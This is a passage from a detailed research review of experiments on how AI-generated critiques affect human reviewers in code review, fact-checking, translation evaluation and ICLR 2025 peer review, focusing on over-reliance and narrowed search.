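The observed figure was 50%. At one extreme, GPT-4 may have listed only issues that the developers would have found anyway, so its 42% lay entirely within their 50%. At the other, the developers may have searched less once they had a review. They would then have kept the 42% and found only 8 of the remaining 58 percentage points, about one in seven, although a full search would have found about half.

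The calculation is rough because 42% is a mean and both figures of 50% are medians, and a median can stay the same when the mean changes. For example, five reviews that find 25%, 50%, 50%, 50% and 75% of the planted issues have the same median as five that find 50%, 50%, 50%, 100% and 100%, but the first group's mean is 50% and the second's is 70%. However, the researchers also ran a regression that used every planted issue separately, and it showed no improvement either.

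Assuming that developers and GPT-4 find issues independently also tends to overstate how many they would find together, because an issue that is hard for a person to see is often hard for a model. Suppose half of the issues are easy and half are hard. Developers might find 85% of the easy ones and 15% of the hard ones, and GPT-4 74% and 10%. Their averages would still be 50% and 42%, but together they would find only 60%.

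Developers may also have deleted some true comments. If they kept only 81% of GPT-4's correct comments about planted issues, as they did of its comments in general, the original sum would fall from 71% to 63%. Allowing for the easy and hard issues as well would lower it to about 52%, which would mean that the developers searched no less. That figure is probably too low, because people would rarely delete a comment about an easy issue that they could have found themselves. But the planted issues alone are not enough to show that the developers searched less.

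The paper doesn't report how often developers with and without GPT-4's review found the planted issues that the review left out, but the researchers have published their data, so someone could work it out.

### How large an effect the experiment could have missed

The regression estimates how GPT-4's review changed the odds of finding a planted issue, after allowing for the program, the language, the type of issue and the developer's experience. The coefficient is −0.004, with a standard error of 0.351. Converting the 95% interval to odds ratios gives

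$$e^{-0.004 \,\pm\, 1.96 \times 0.351} \approx 0.50 \text{ to } 1.98$$

The estimated effect of the review is almost exactly zero, but the review could have helped or harmed considerably. If a developer has a 50% chance of finding an issue without the review, their chance with it could be anywhere from 33% to 66%.

The interval excludes the 71% that two independent searches should reach, which would need an odds ratio of about 2.4, but it includes the 60% and 63% that allow for shared difficulty or deleted comments. It is probably too narrow, because the regression has no term for the individual developer. A careful developer will tend to find several of the issues in a program, so these finds are not fully independent.

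Each condition had 24 reviews, with about four planted issues per review, so reviewers in each condition had fewer than a hundred chances to find one. Reliably detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share of issues found would take nearly 400 chances per condition, even if all were independent. Tufano and colleagues acknowledge that the study may have been too small and ask for replications.

### Narrowed search

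The lines that developers commented on are better evidence that those given GPT-4's review searched less widely. The 24 unaided reviews covered 484 distinct lines of code, and the 24 that started from GPT-4's review covered 371. Individual reviews did not cover fewer lines with GPT-4's review (the estimate is 5.3 more, with a standard error of 11.8). The total fell because developers given the same review commented on the same places, while those working alone each noticed something different. For the Java number converter, the three unaided developers reported eight issues on lines that no one else in their group mentioned, compared with three issues for the three developers given GPT-4's review.

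If GPT-4 had only listed issues that people find anyway, and developers had searched as usual, they would still have commented on the scattered lines that only one of them would notice, and the total would have stayed near 484. Instead it fell by 23%, even though the reviews contained 50% more issues.

This evidence is indirect because it counts the lines that developers commented on, and a developer may read a method closely without commenting on it. Some comments also cover more lines than others, so two or three people who habitually select a whole method could account for much of the 113-line gap. The paper doesn't test whether the gap in the combined totals could be due to chance.

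The issues that developers found themselves suggest the same thing, but no more conclusively. Excluding the issues they kept from GPT-4's review, developers added 4.7, compared with the 7.7 they found when working alone. Whether they searched less depends on how many of those 7.7 GPT-4 had already listed. If it had listed 42% of them, the same share as for planted issues, 4.5 would remain to be found, and the overlap alone would explain the drop to 4.7. If it had listed only 10%, 6.9 would remain, and the developers must have searched much less.

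The lower figure comes from Crupi, Tufano and Bavota (2026), in *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review*. They had GPT-4 Turbo review files from 179 pull requests (changes that programmers propose to a shared project) and compared its comments with 447 by human reviewers. The model raised only 10% of the points people raised. The reviewers presumably knew their projects well, while the model saw one changed file at a time, although showing it more files reduced the overlap further. The overlap is probably higher for a small program that needs no outside knowledge, as it seems to have been for the planted issues. So the overlap in the experiment may lie anywhere between the two figures.

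Crupi and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on the 29-developer experiment, overstate its result. They say that a ready-made review leads reviewers to look only at the places it mentions, but developers given GPT-4's review still added nearly five issues each.

There is some evidence that a complete, correct list of the planted issues did not narrow developers' search for other issues. Developers who received the list reported 9.6 issues, 4.0 from the list and about 5.6 others. Unaided developers reported 7.7, and if they found half of the four or so planted issues, they found about 5.7 others. This estimate is loose, because the standard error for the number of issues reported is about 1.3. The complete list was also less than half as long as GPT-4's typical review, and four comments may leave a reviewer more time and patience to search than nine.

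An earlier experiment with comments written by people also found no narrowing. For *Primers or Reminders?*, Spadini and colleagues had 85 participants, two-thirds of them practitioners and the rest students, review Java code with or without an existing comment visible. When the comment concerned a type of bug that reviewers don't normally consider, participants became more likely to find another bug of that type and no less likely to find other types. But unlike a single comment, which may act as a reminder, a list that covers the whole program may make the review look finished. A respondent to a company survey in *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) feared that colleagues would ignore code because "if any other issue exists, the bot would have written it."

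Limited attention could narrow a reviewer's search even if they don't trust the model. Tufano and colleagues cite an experiment by Fregnan and colleagues in which 106 participants reviewed changes to several files and were more likely to find a bug if its file came early in the order. A developer who spends the first quarter of an hour checking nine comments may have less energy left for the rest of the program. Tufano and colleagues therefore advise showing the model's review only after the developer has finished their own.

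### Minor issues and no time saved

GPT-4's reviews might still have been useful if the unplanted issues they raised were important. To find out, Tufano and colleagues asked two developers from outside the study to rate issues from 1 (the programmer could leave it alone) to 3 (the code should not be accepted with it). Planted issues averaged 2.2. Other issues averaged 1.8 when unaided developers had found them and 1.6 when they came from GPT-4. In one comment that both raters considered minor, GPT-4 praised a method's logic and suggested adding comments to explain it, although the code was already clear enough. GPT-4 also missed a planted bug that made the number converter use base 8 instead of base 16 for hexadecimal numbers.

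The planted issues were significantly more severe than the others, but the paper reports no separate test of the difference between 1.8 and 1.6. The two raters also agreed only modestly, with a weighted kappa of 0.315 (0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement), though they were two points apart on only 5% of issues. Judging by these ratings, GPT-4 mostly added lesser issues to the reviews, but its additions were not clearly more trivial than people's own.

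The raters also had no way to mark a comment as false. The paper says that developers considered most of GPT-4's issues valid, but its evidence is that they kept them, which doesn't show that the issues were real. Crupi and colleagues checked 292 comments that GPT-4 Turbo had made and human reviewers had not, and judged only about 40% of them meaningful. In the 29-developer experiment, GPT-4's average review contained about 1.7 planted issues and 7.1 others. Even if every comment that developers deleted was among the others, they kept about three-quarters of those. If these comments were no better than the ones Crupi and colleagues checked, developers kept many that they should have deleted. But GPT-4 may well have made better comments on small, complete programs than on a single file from a large project, and the developers may have applied a different standard from Crupi and colleagues.

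The ready-made reviews saved no time. Developers took 42 minutes on average without a review, 56 with GPT-4's review and 57 with the complete list. None of these differences was statistically significant, and the researchers discarded 13 of the 72 timings as measurement errors, so it isn't clear that the reviews slowed anyone down. The medians for unaided developers and those with GPT-4's review were only five minutes apart, which suggests that a few long sessions account for much of the difference between the two averages.

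Developers' confidence in their reviews barely changed. On a five-point scale, and after adjusting for program and experience, it was 0.10 points higher with GPT-4's review and 0.18 points higher with the complete list, each with a standard error of 0.21. Developers who had missed half of the planted issues were therefore about as confident as those who had reported nearly all of them, so asking reviewers how confident they were would help little in deciding which reviews to trust.

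### A list with nothing false in it

The researchers included the complete list to see how developers would treat a future tool that caught everything. Developers kept almost every comment but took as long as those who had GPT-4's flawed reviews. A perfect review therefore makes the result more complete but apparently doesn't speed up the work, at least while developers can't know that the review is perfect.

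This condition can't show whether developers deferred to the tool, because all of its comments were correct and developers would have kept them whether or not they checked them. The timings suggest at least some checking, although some of the time must have gone on the issues developers added themselves. Those with the complete list spent an average of 17 minutes reading and writing comments, compared with 12 for those who wrote a review from scratch, even though the list already supplied four comments.

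The researchers did not measure deference, which would have required adding false comments to the list and counting how many the developers kept. Developers deleted about one issue in five, so they did not accept everything. Some of GPT-4's comments may have been false, but nobody recorded which, so we can't tell whether the developers deleted the right ones.

A newer experiment, *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), did include wrong suggestions. Its 385 participants reviewed a change to a program and had to accept or reject a proposed revision of the code. They accepted wrong revisions more often when the code was complex. Labelling the revision as the work of an AI or of a person had no statistically supported effect.

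Participants in that study judged a proposed fix, and a wrong fix may be easier or harder to spot than a false complaint. Still, if complexity has the same effect on complaints, the 29-developer experiment would tend to understate deference in ordinary work, because Tufano and colleagues deliberately chose programs that any experienced developer could understand. Large projects are full of code that is much harder to follow.

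### No repeat with a newer model

No published experiment appears to have repeated this design with a model from 2025 or 2026. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (October 2026), a paper about AI code reviewers, still cites the 29-developer experiment when it warns against trusting their reviews too much.

Eye-tracking could settle whether developers read less of the code or read it all and have less to say. No eye-tracking study seems to have shown reviewers an AI's comments. The closest is *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026), which tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four short Python files. Some passages were labelled as written by an AI tool, though people had written all of the code. Participants looked at a passage for longer when it had the label, by up to 60% for more complex code. Their eyes moved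 in jumps of about the same length with and without the label, which Khojah and colleagues take as a sign that participants read equally thoroughly.

The researchers planted faults to make the task realistic but did not measure how many people found them, so the study can't show whether people who looked longer found more. The labels also marked code that still had to be reviewed, whereas a critique marks a problem that somebody appears to have reviewed already. Labels may well make people more careful, and critiques less careful. Researchers could test this with the same equipment by comparing how long reviewers look at the lines that a ready-made review doesn't mention, with and without that review on the screen.

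Repeating the study with a better model would probably give a more favourable overall result, even if developers behaved exactly as they did in 2024. Suppose the model listed 70% of the planted issues and developers still found only one in seven of the rest. The final review would then cover about 74% of the issues, against 50% for developers working alone. If the assisted developers searched as fully as they do when working alone, they would find half of the remaining issues and reach 85%. The assisted developers would therefore look much more thorough than the unaided ones, and only someone who checked the issues the model had missed would see the 11-point shortfall.

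## Raters shown wrong assistance in fact-checking and translation

The experiment with 29 developers couldn't measure deference because nobody recorded which of GPT-4's comments were false. Google DeepMind's fact-checking experiments and two translation studies included cases where the researchers knew the assistant was wrong. The fact-checkers often followed the assistant in these cases. The first translation study reported little automation bias (uncritical acceptance of a machine's suggestions), but it tested a different and easier kind of mistake.

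### A fact-checking assistant

For *Human-AI Complementarity*, the DeepMind researchers took 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini, Google's chatbot, had given to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. A typical sentence, from an answer about green lakes, states that phosphorus and nitrogen act as fertilisers for algae. Annotators judged whether each sentence was accurate, and the researchers compared these judgements with the majority verdict of three people specially trained in fact-checking.

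The assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had fine-tuned to check facts. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected word-for-word quotations, explained whether they supported each claim, and gave a verdict on the whole sentence. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs, and took the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of the remaining outputs that agreed with that verdict. For example, if the verdict was "accurate" in 20 of 33 remaining outputs, the final verdict was "accurate" with 61% confidence.

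The assistant was right on 87.7% of the sentences. The 475 people who first did the task unaided were right 75.1% of the time. The team had recruited them online and had not chosen them for skill at fact-checking. Because the assistant was more accurate than they were overall, the main comparison uses the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower. The assistant was right on 60.5% of these, and a majority vote of unaided annotators was right on 71.3%.

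Ten new groups, averaging 72 people each, then checked sentences that included these 280. One group worked alone, and each of the others saw a different selection from the assistant's output. In the version with two opposed arguments, one output argued that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. The table gives the accuracy of individual annotators for the main versions:

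| Help shown | All 280 sentences | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results only | 68.7% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| The same, with confidence | no clear change | 84% | worse (p < .001) |
| Verdict and confidence only | no clear change | better | worse (p = .042) |
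| Two opposed arguments | 64.9% | no clear change | no clear change |

The paper shows the 45% only in a chart, but it follows from the other figures:

$$\frac{69.8\% - 0.605 \times 86\%}{0.395} \approx 45\%$$

When the assistant was wrong, people who saw its verdict with quotations and reasoning did about 16 points worse than people who had no help. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < .001), though it comes from only about 110 sentences.

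The paper found no statistically significant harm from showing raters a verdict alone or reasoning without a verdict. But both lowered accuracy on the sentences the assistant got wrong, and the smallest p-value was only just above .05, so these results don't show that reasoning is harmless when the verdict is hidden.

### Why the most useful help did the most harm

The researchers counted every answer as either "accurate" or "inaccurate", so an annotator who got a sentence wrong when the assistant was wrong had nearly always agreed with it. We can therefore compare how far the help moved people towards the assistant's verdict when it was right and when it was wrong. Showing people quotations, reasoning and a verdict raised agreement from 71% to 86% in the first case and from about 39% to 55% in the second. These rises are about the same size, but the first should have been much larger if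 people had used the reasoning to tell good verdicts from bad ones.

When raters saw only search results and quotations, agreement rose by eight points if the assistant was right and fell slightly if it was wrong. This effect was smaller but more useful, because it depended on whether the assistant was right.

Showing people everything the assistant produced helped them most when the assistant was right, but it also misled them most when the assistant was wrong. Search results alone and the two opposed arguments didn't mislead people, but they didn't help either, and the researchers suspect that people may have ignored them. The opposed arguments are a poor test of debate in general, because they were twice as long as the next longest form of help and the model had no training in arguing both sides.

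Average accuracy can hide the harm from wrong assistance. The full explanation improved accuracy by about 15 points when the assistant was right and lowered it by about 16 points when it was wrong, which gives a small average gain on these difficult sentences. If the effects were the same for an assistant that is right 88% of the time, average accuracy would rise by about 11 points, but annotators would still do worse than unaided people on the other 12%. Their mistakes would also tend to match the assistant's, so the errors would not cancel out in training.

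The evidence for showing quotations alone is weaker than the evidence against showing everything. The overall improvement from 67.3% to 73.3% has a p-value of .023, but the researchers compared nine kinds of help with the unaided group. If none of them worked and the nine tests were independent, there would still be about a 37% chance of at least one p-value below .05. It is also unclear why the quotations did no harm. The researchers classified sentences by whether the assistant's final verdict was wrong, but the quotations it had found might still have been correct and relevant.

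### Warnings, money and practice

The instructions warned annotators that the assistant was still learning and could make mistakes, and the display included a reminder that its output could be misleading. Some people also saw its confidence, which was at most 62% for these sentences and was labelled "low". They still did worse than unaided people when the assistant was wrong.

The team also offered some annotators a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their answers right. On the sentences the assistant got wrong, unaided annotators were right 67.1% of the time with the bonus and 61.4% without it. Those offered the bonus who saw the assistant's reasoning and verdict were right only roughly 40% of the time (converted from the regression estimate), so paying for accuracy didn't eliminate over-reliance.

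Practice did not solve the problem either. In a later round, unaided annotators from the same pool scored 74.1% on the low-confidence sentences, up from 67.3%. Quotations no longer made a clear difference, and people who saw all the assistance, including the confidence, scored 70.0%, significantly worse than those without help (p = .004). As people get better at a task, a weak assistant can help them less but can still mislead them.

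Every version of the assistance also made annotators slower. Search results on their own slowed them the most, perhaps because annotators who saw nothing else read the results carefully.

### Leaving the confident cases to the model

The researchers instead accepted the assistant's verdict on sentences where its confidence was above 62%, and used a majority vote of people for the other 280. This raised accuracy over the whole set from 87.7% to 89.3%. When the voters could see search results and quotations, accuracy reached 91.3%.

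Dividing the work by confidence succeeds only if people do better than the model on the low-confidence sentences. They did here, as the model's accuracy fell by 27 points on those sentences and people's fell much less. The division also kept annotators from seeing a possibly wrong verdict from the model on the sentences where they could contribute most.

The rise from 89.3% to 91.3% probably overstates the value of the quotations. Raters from earlier rounds could join the group that saw quotations, so many in that group had already practised, while the unaided votes came from the first round. In the later round, where both groups had practised, overall accuracy was 90.3% without help and 90.5% with quotations. The researchers also chose the 62% threshold on the same sentences they used to measure accuracy, so the gain might be smaller on new sentences.

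The method does not correct errors that the assistant makes confidently. Based on the published figures, the assistant was wrong about roughly 125 of the 1,638 sentences it did not pass to a person. Overall accuracy was 91.3%, which leaves about 167 errors, so about three-quarters of the errors are in sentences that even more careful annotators would never see.

### Marking translation errors in advance

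In translation, developers already hire people to find errors in AI output. The annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) ranks competing systems partly by asking professional annotators to mark mistakes in the systems' translations. In one method, error span annotation, annotators highlight each error, label it minor or major, and then score the translation from 0 to 100.

In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) had GPT-4 highlight likely errors before 21 professional translators scored each translation. The translators could delete, change or add marks, and the model did not suggest a score. They evaluated English–German translations of 207 short passages. These translations came from 13 sources, one of them human. The researchers had the model err towards marking too much because they expected people to remove a false mark faster than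 they could find a missing one.

In the best-known result, assistance cut the time per marked error from 71 seconds to 31. But the time per passage fell by only about 10%, from 58 seconds to 52. The rest of the apparent saving comes from counting the model's marks as the annotator's output. Unaided annotators marked 0.45 errors per passage and assisted ones 1.63, but the model had already marked 1.51. An annotator who accepted every mark without checking it closely would have looked very efficient by this measure.

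The 71 seconds per error for unaided raters is also hard to reconcile with the other figures. For aided raters, dividing 52 seconds by 1.63 errors gives about 32 seconds per error, close to the published 31. For unaided raters, dividing 58 seconds by 0.45 errors gives 129, so the published 71 cannot be the same simple ratio. The time per passage is the safer guide to how much time raters need.

Assisted annotators added their own marks to the model's. A breakdown of their edits implies that they added roughly 0.4 marks per passage, nearly as many as unaided people made in total. Some of these additions were just repositioned marks, because moving a mark meant deleting it and drawing another nearby.

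### Did the translators defer?

Zouhar and colleagues tested whether annotators still read the unmarked text by inserting nonsense into some translations without marking it. In one example, a sentence about postponing a meeting ended with "squirrels are never". Each annotator also saw the original version of the same translation.

| | Unaided | With marks |
|---|---|---|
| Marked the inserted nonsense | 56% | 71% |
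| Marked more errors in the damaged version | 54% | 61% |
| Gave the damaged version a lower score | 86% | 76% |

The paper averages these three measures, getting 65% without help and 69% with it, and treats this as a sign that annotators kept paying attention. But while assisted annotators marked the nonsense more often, they were less likely to score the damaged translation below the original. This was the only measure on which they did worse, and the score matters more for ranking translations. Many unaided annotators evidently noticed the damage and lowered the score without marking anything. An interface already full of marks may encourage people to add another, which would raise the marking rate even if nobody read more carefully.

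Two other checks are also only partly reassuring. Annotators edited the model's marks as much at the end of the task as at the beginning. This suggests that they did not become more trusting, but it doesn't show that they trusted the model the right amount to begin with. They also accepted 84% of the model's marks in the document before a nonsense passage and 73% in the one after it. Seeing an obvious mistake made them more sceptical for a while, so the test may have made them more alert than they would be in ordinary work.

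When the model marked nothing in a passage, annotators added nothing 88% of the time, and the paper takes this as confirmation that the model rarely misses errors. But annotators who had stopped looking for errors would produce the same figure. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) also gives reason to doubt that the model's recall was so high. In that study, two automatic error finders, one of them a GPT-4o version of this marking system, covered only 33–44% of the errors that highly skilled translators marked.

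The scores give some evidence that the marks helped. Assisted annotators' scores matched an independent set of expert annotations slightly better than unaided scores did. Two assisted annotators also agreed with each other more than two unaided ones did (a correlation of 0.53, against 0.38), though seeing the same marks would make their scores more similar whether or not the marks were right.

In the paper, GPT-4 produced the marks, and a GPT-4 translation system ranked first both by those marks and by the assisted annotators' judgments. The researchers concluded that their method favours systems built on the same model as the marker, and suggested using two different models to produce the marks. In RLHF, annotators could pick up the same bias if the critic comes from the same family as the model being trained.

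### False marks among real ones

The nonsense test covered only errors that the model had missed. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) tested at Google what annotators do with errors that the model has invented, which are closer to a wrong verdict in fact-checking or a hallucinated bug in code.

They took one document in each of two language pairs and added false error marks to randomly chosen passages of one or two words that no human annotator had marked. They labelled each false mark a major error and gave it a random category. The researchers then mixed the false marks with one annotator's real marks and gave the documents to professional translators without telling them where the marks came from.

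On average, annotators left 12.8% of the false marks unchanged for Chinese–English and 24.8% for English–German. The medians were lower, at 8.8% and 13.5%, because a few people accepted far more than the rest. One English–German annotator kept 78.8%. An average can hide an annotator who approves almost anything, but planting a few false marks is an easy way to find one.

The test probably understates how often professionals accept plausible mistakes, because the marks were random. Most of these annotators could presumably see at once that a random pair of words contained no major error. When a model wrongly flags an error, the flag usually has some connection with the text, and a critique adds a reason to believe it.

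Riley and colleagues also had annotators revise error marks from two automatic systems. For every 100 automatic marks, annotators deleted 25 to 29 and added 174 to 202 of their own, so they clearly kept searching. These averages imply a total of roughly 245 to 277 marks, compared with about 270 when people worked unaided. The help apparently changed which errors people reported more than how many.

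Starting from the systems' marks also seems to have made the results somewhat more accurate. Apart from one tie, annotators who did so agreed better than unaided annotators with a reference that other people had made by revising human marks. They took 12% less time for one language pair and 2% less for the other. These savings are modest, like the 10% per passage in the earlier study.

### What translation researchers have done since

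Pre-marking is now available but is not the usual practice. *Pearmut* (Zouhar and Kocmi, 2026) presents a free annotation tool that includes it, and *TranslationCorrect* (2025) shows predicted errors to people correcting a translation. WMT used the ordinary method for most languages in 2025 (Kocmi, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). For 2026 it adopted Pearmut but chose to save time in another way, by showing annotators three translations of the same text side by side.

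*Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) tested that arrangement on English–Japanese translations. Showing annotators three translations at once cut the time per passage by 31%, from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds, and their scores differed less from one another. The time saved is about three times that from pre-marking, and the method doesn't rely on a model's assessment of the translations.

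Pre-marking is still not clearly safe with newer models. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) compared four recent models with human annotators. On a scale where 1 means complete agreement, two people's marks overlapped at 0.51, and a model's marks overlapped with a person's at 0.39 to 0.44. For minor errors, the corresponding figures were 0.33 and at most 0.17. The models were not the strongest available in 2026, and the people may sometimes have been wrong. Even so, a current model's marks would probably draw attention away from some errors that people would report.

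### Why the results differ

The fact-checking and translation results conflict less than their headline claims suggest, because the studies tested different mistakes. The fact-checkers saw a wrong conclusion with a persuasive case for it, whereas the translators in the 2024 study only had to notice nonsense that the model had overlooked. When Riley and colleagues gave translators false marks, a minority of annotators often accepted them, even though the marks came without any argument.

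The form of help probably matters too. A highlighted phrase shows annotators where to look but lets them decide the score, whereas a verdict gives them the answer they are supposed to provide. On this view, the highlights in translation resemble the quotations in the fact-checking experiment, though highlights do mark something as wrong.

Another likely reason is that people could check the help more easily in translation. A translator can compare a marked phrase with the original in seconds, whereas a fact-checker who doubts a verdict may have to search the web, judge the sources and rebut the assistant's reasoning, which is much more work than accepting the verdict.

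The translators were professionals, while DeepMind recruited from a general pool. This may explain some of the gap, but the practised fact-checkers still did worse with the full output. DeepMind also chose a set of sentences on which its assistant was wrong four times in ten. This error rate affects the average benefit and perhaps how persuasive the assistant was, but it can't by itself explain why people did worse on the sentences the assistant got wrong.

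### Critiques of summaries and code

Critiques usually give reasons without a verdict on the whole answer, so they most resemble the fact-checking display with reasoning and no verdict, where the harm was uncertain. But many critiques come close to giving a verdict. A comment that a line of code is dangerous gives the annotator a conclusion about that line and, unlike the opposed arguments, presents only one side.

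For summaries, the translation results are probably the better guide to complaints about accuracy, because the annotator can check them against the source text. One such complaint concerned a summary that called a golf course a court. The translation results are a poorer guide to complaints about missing information. People disagree about what a summary should include, so researchers would struggle even to define over-reliance in those cases.

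A quick test can refute some false claims about code, which makes them similar to marked phrases in a translation. Others take research to refute, like fact-checking verdicts. The fact-checking result suggests that annotators will more often accept false claims that need research, and that a bonus or a general warning won't do much to prevent that.

Showing annotators a critique of each of the two answers they are choosing between is similar to showing them opposed arguments. OpenAI tested this with pairs of programs and also found no clear benefit. The similarity is loose, because each critique was about a different program, while the opposed arguments were about the same sentence.

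The results for quotations suggest that the model could instead show the annotator the relevant passage of the source, or a program's output on a revealing input, and leave the annotator to decide whether anything is wrong. Saunders and colleagues added quotations to their critiques but didn't try quotations in place of critiques. An experiment with planted flaws could compare quotations with critiques, provided it also included false critiques and flawless answers.

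Dividing the work between people and a model according to the model's confidence would be harder for summaries and code than for facts. Developers would need a model whose stated confidence matched its accuracy, and for summaries they often have no reliable answers to check that against. They would also have to send people a random sample of the cases in which the model was confident. Otherwise its confident errors would go straight into the reward model's training data, and nobody would find out how common they were.

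## Model feedback given after the human has written: reviews at ICLR 2025

If a ready-made critique narrows people's search, they could write their own first, as Tufano and colleagues advised after their experiment with professional developers. The largest study of this approach took place at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine-learning conference. An AI system commented on reviews of papers after reviewers had submitted them. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, report that the comments led more reviewers to revise their reviews and made the reviews longer. They didn't measure whether reviewers found more flaws in the papers.

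### How the system commented on a review

Each ICLR paper gets about four reviews, which list its strengths and weaknesses, ask the authors questions and give scores. The researchers randomly divided the papers into three equal groups, in which the system would comment on none, half or all of a paper's reviews. This put 22,467 reviews in the feedback group and 22,364 in the control group.

The system looked for three kinds of weakness in a review:

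- vague or unsupported criticism, such as a complaint that a paper isn't novel, with no mention of similar earlier work;
- a question or objection that the paper already answers;
- an unprofessional remark, such as a personal attack on the authors.

Thakkar and colleagues designed the model to improve the points already in a review, not to suggest new ones, so it did not look for flaws that the reviewer had missed. Its input included the paper and the review but not the reviewer's scores.

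Claude Sonnet 3.5, an Anthropic model from June 2024, did the work in several steps:

1. Two copies of the model separately drafted comments on the review.
2. A third copy merged the two lists and removed duplicates.
3. A fourth checked the comments against the paper, corrected or deleted wrong ones, and removed nitpicks and empty praise.
4. A fifth paired each remaining comment with the passage of the review it concerned.
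5. Four automatic tests checked that the comments made a suggestion, addressed the reviewer and not the authors, added something to what the reviewer had written, and had the right format. If the comments failed, the system started again, and after a second failure it sent nothing.

The process took about a minute and cost about 50 cents per review. Of the 22,467 selected reviews, 18,946 received comments, the system classified another 2,692 as needing none, and 829 failed the tests. The 3,521 reviews without comments were therefore 15.7% of those selected. The paper reports this share as less than 8%, but that is their share of all reviews in the study.

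About an hour after submitting a review, the reviewer saw a reply on the conference website that only they and the programme chairs could see. It contained three or four comments on average. Reviewers knew that an AI had written the comments, and they could ignore them or edit their review until the review period ended. One reviewer had asked how a method performed on Llama, Meta's language model. The AI pointed to a table of results for Llama 2, and the reviewer asked instead about Llama 3 on a particular dataset.

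### More revisions, but not much longer ones

Of the reviewers who received comments, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% in the control group, so roughly a third of the revisions would probably have happened anyway. The comparison slightly favours the system, because the 26.6% excludes reviews that the system rated as good enough already. Of all the reviews selected for feedback, at least 22.4% were revised, so the comments raised the rate by at least 13 points, and perhaps by less than the 17 that the paper reports.

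The table gives lengths in words:

| | Control group | Feedback group | Received comments, did not revise | Received comments and revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average change in review length | +7 | +21 | +2 | +80 |
| Authors' answer to the review | 807 | 855 | 840 | 896 |
| Reviewer's reply to the authors | 110 | 116 | 115 | 129 |

Random assignment makes the control and feedback groups comparable, so the increase of about 14 words in the average review can be attributed to being selected for feedback. The 80-word figure covers only reviewers who chose to revise. They tended to submit early, and may have been more organised or committed than those who did not revise.

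Reviewers who revised without comments seem to have added nearly as much. If the 9.4% who revised account for all of the control group's average increase of 7 words, they added about 74 words each. If everyone else in the group added 2 words, as people who ignored the comments did, those who revised added about 54 each. So the comments mainly led more people to revise, and may have made each revision only somewhat longer.

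Authors wrote 6% more in response to reviews in the feedback group, and the reviewers' replies were 5.5% longer. Thakkar and colleagues see this as a sign of greater engagement. That is plausible, but authors may also write more because reviewers who give more specific feedback ask them for more.

The comments had little or no effect on reviewers' scores. During the review period, 8.1% of reviewers who received comments changed a score, compared with 7.5% of the control group. After the authors had responded, the figures were 31.7% and 30.6%. Average score changes did not differ significantly between the two randomised groups. Among reviewers who received comments, those who revised their reviews became more confident in their judgement than those who didn't, but nobody checked whether they had become more accurate.

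The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one review in the feedback group and 30.8% of papers with none. This difference is not statistically significant. With three equal groups of papers, its 95% confidence interval is about −0.3 to +3.3 percentage points, so the study rules out a large effect on acceptance but not a small one.

### Counting and rating the revisions

Reviewers took up 12,222 suggestions, or about 18% of those they received. Claude Sonnet 3.5 made this count too, by comparing the original and revised reviews. It agreed with a person on 92% of the 222 suggestions checked by hand. The researchers re-examined the 15 disagreements and decided that the person had been wrong in ten, though knowing the model's answers may have influenced their decisions.

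The count also includes changes that reviewers would have made without the comments. The researchers could have estimated how many by generating comments on the control group's reviews, keeping them hidden, and checking how often reviewers made the suggested changes anyway.

Two AI researchers then compared the original and revised versions of 100 reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality*, the conference's summary of the study by Zou and Thakkar, describes this as an improvement "in 89% of the cases". But the 100 examples came only from reviewers who had revised their reviews, received three or four comments, and incorporated more than 60% of them. Nearly three-quarters of the reviewers who received comments made no substantial change.

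Without revised reviews from the control group, we can't tell from the ratings whether the AI's comments improved a review more than reconsidering it without them would have. Length may also have influenced the raters. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Goldberg and colleagues in which evaluators gave higher ratings to reviews that the experimenters had lengthened without adding useful information.

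### Clearer criticism and real flaws

A review can become clearer and more useful to authors without reporting any new flaw. One ICLR reviewer had objected that a paper tested its method only on image classification. The system suggested two questions about other visual tasks, and the reviewer added both word for word. This made the review longer and more specific, but the reviewer had already raised the limitation.

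Asking reviewers for reasons can also lead them to return to the paper. Another reviewer had complained that three theorems relied on a strong assumption. Prompted by the system to explain why this was a problem, the reviewer cited two earlier papers that went beyond the assumption, acknowledged the authors' explanation of when it holds, and turned the complaint into a suggestion for future work. The revision probably took some checking, though it made the criticism milder.

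The Llama comment helped in another way, by replacing a question that the paper had at least partly answered. Corrections like this could raise a review's precision, but they were rare because the system was supposed to point out a misunderstanding only if it was certain and could quote the paper. Most of its comments asked reviewers to make a vague point more specific.

Nobody planted flaws in the ICLR papers or checked whether the reviewers' criticisms were true, so the study does not measure recall. Human reviewers can miss a lot. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment at another machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that researchers had inserted into a paper. GPT-4 could identify some inserted flaws. A system that comments only on what reviewers have written would have done little to help the other 78 reviewers find the flaw.

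### What writing first protects, and what it costs

The reviewer has already read the paper and decided what to criticise when the model's comments arrive, so the comments can't narrow the reviewer's search for problems. The problems the reviewer found also stay in the review unless the reviewer removes them. This advantage follows from the order of the steps, but the ICLR study didn't test it, because no group saw a model's comments before writing.

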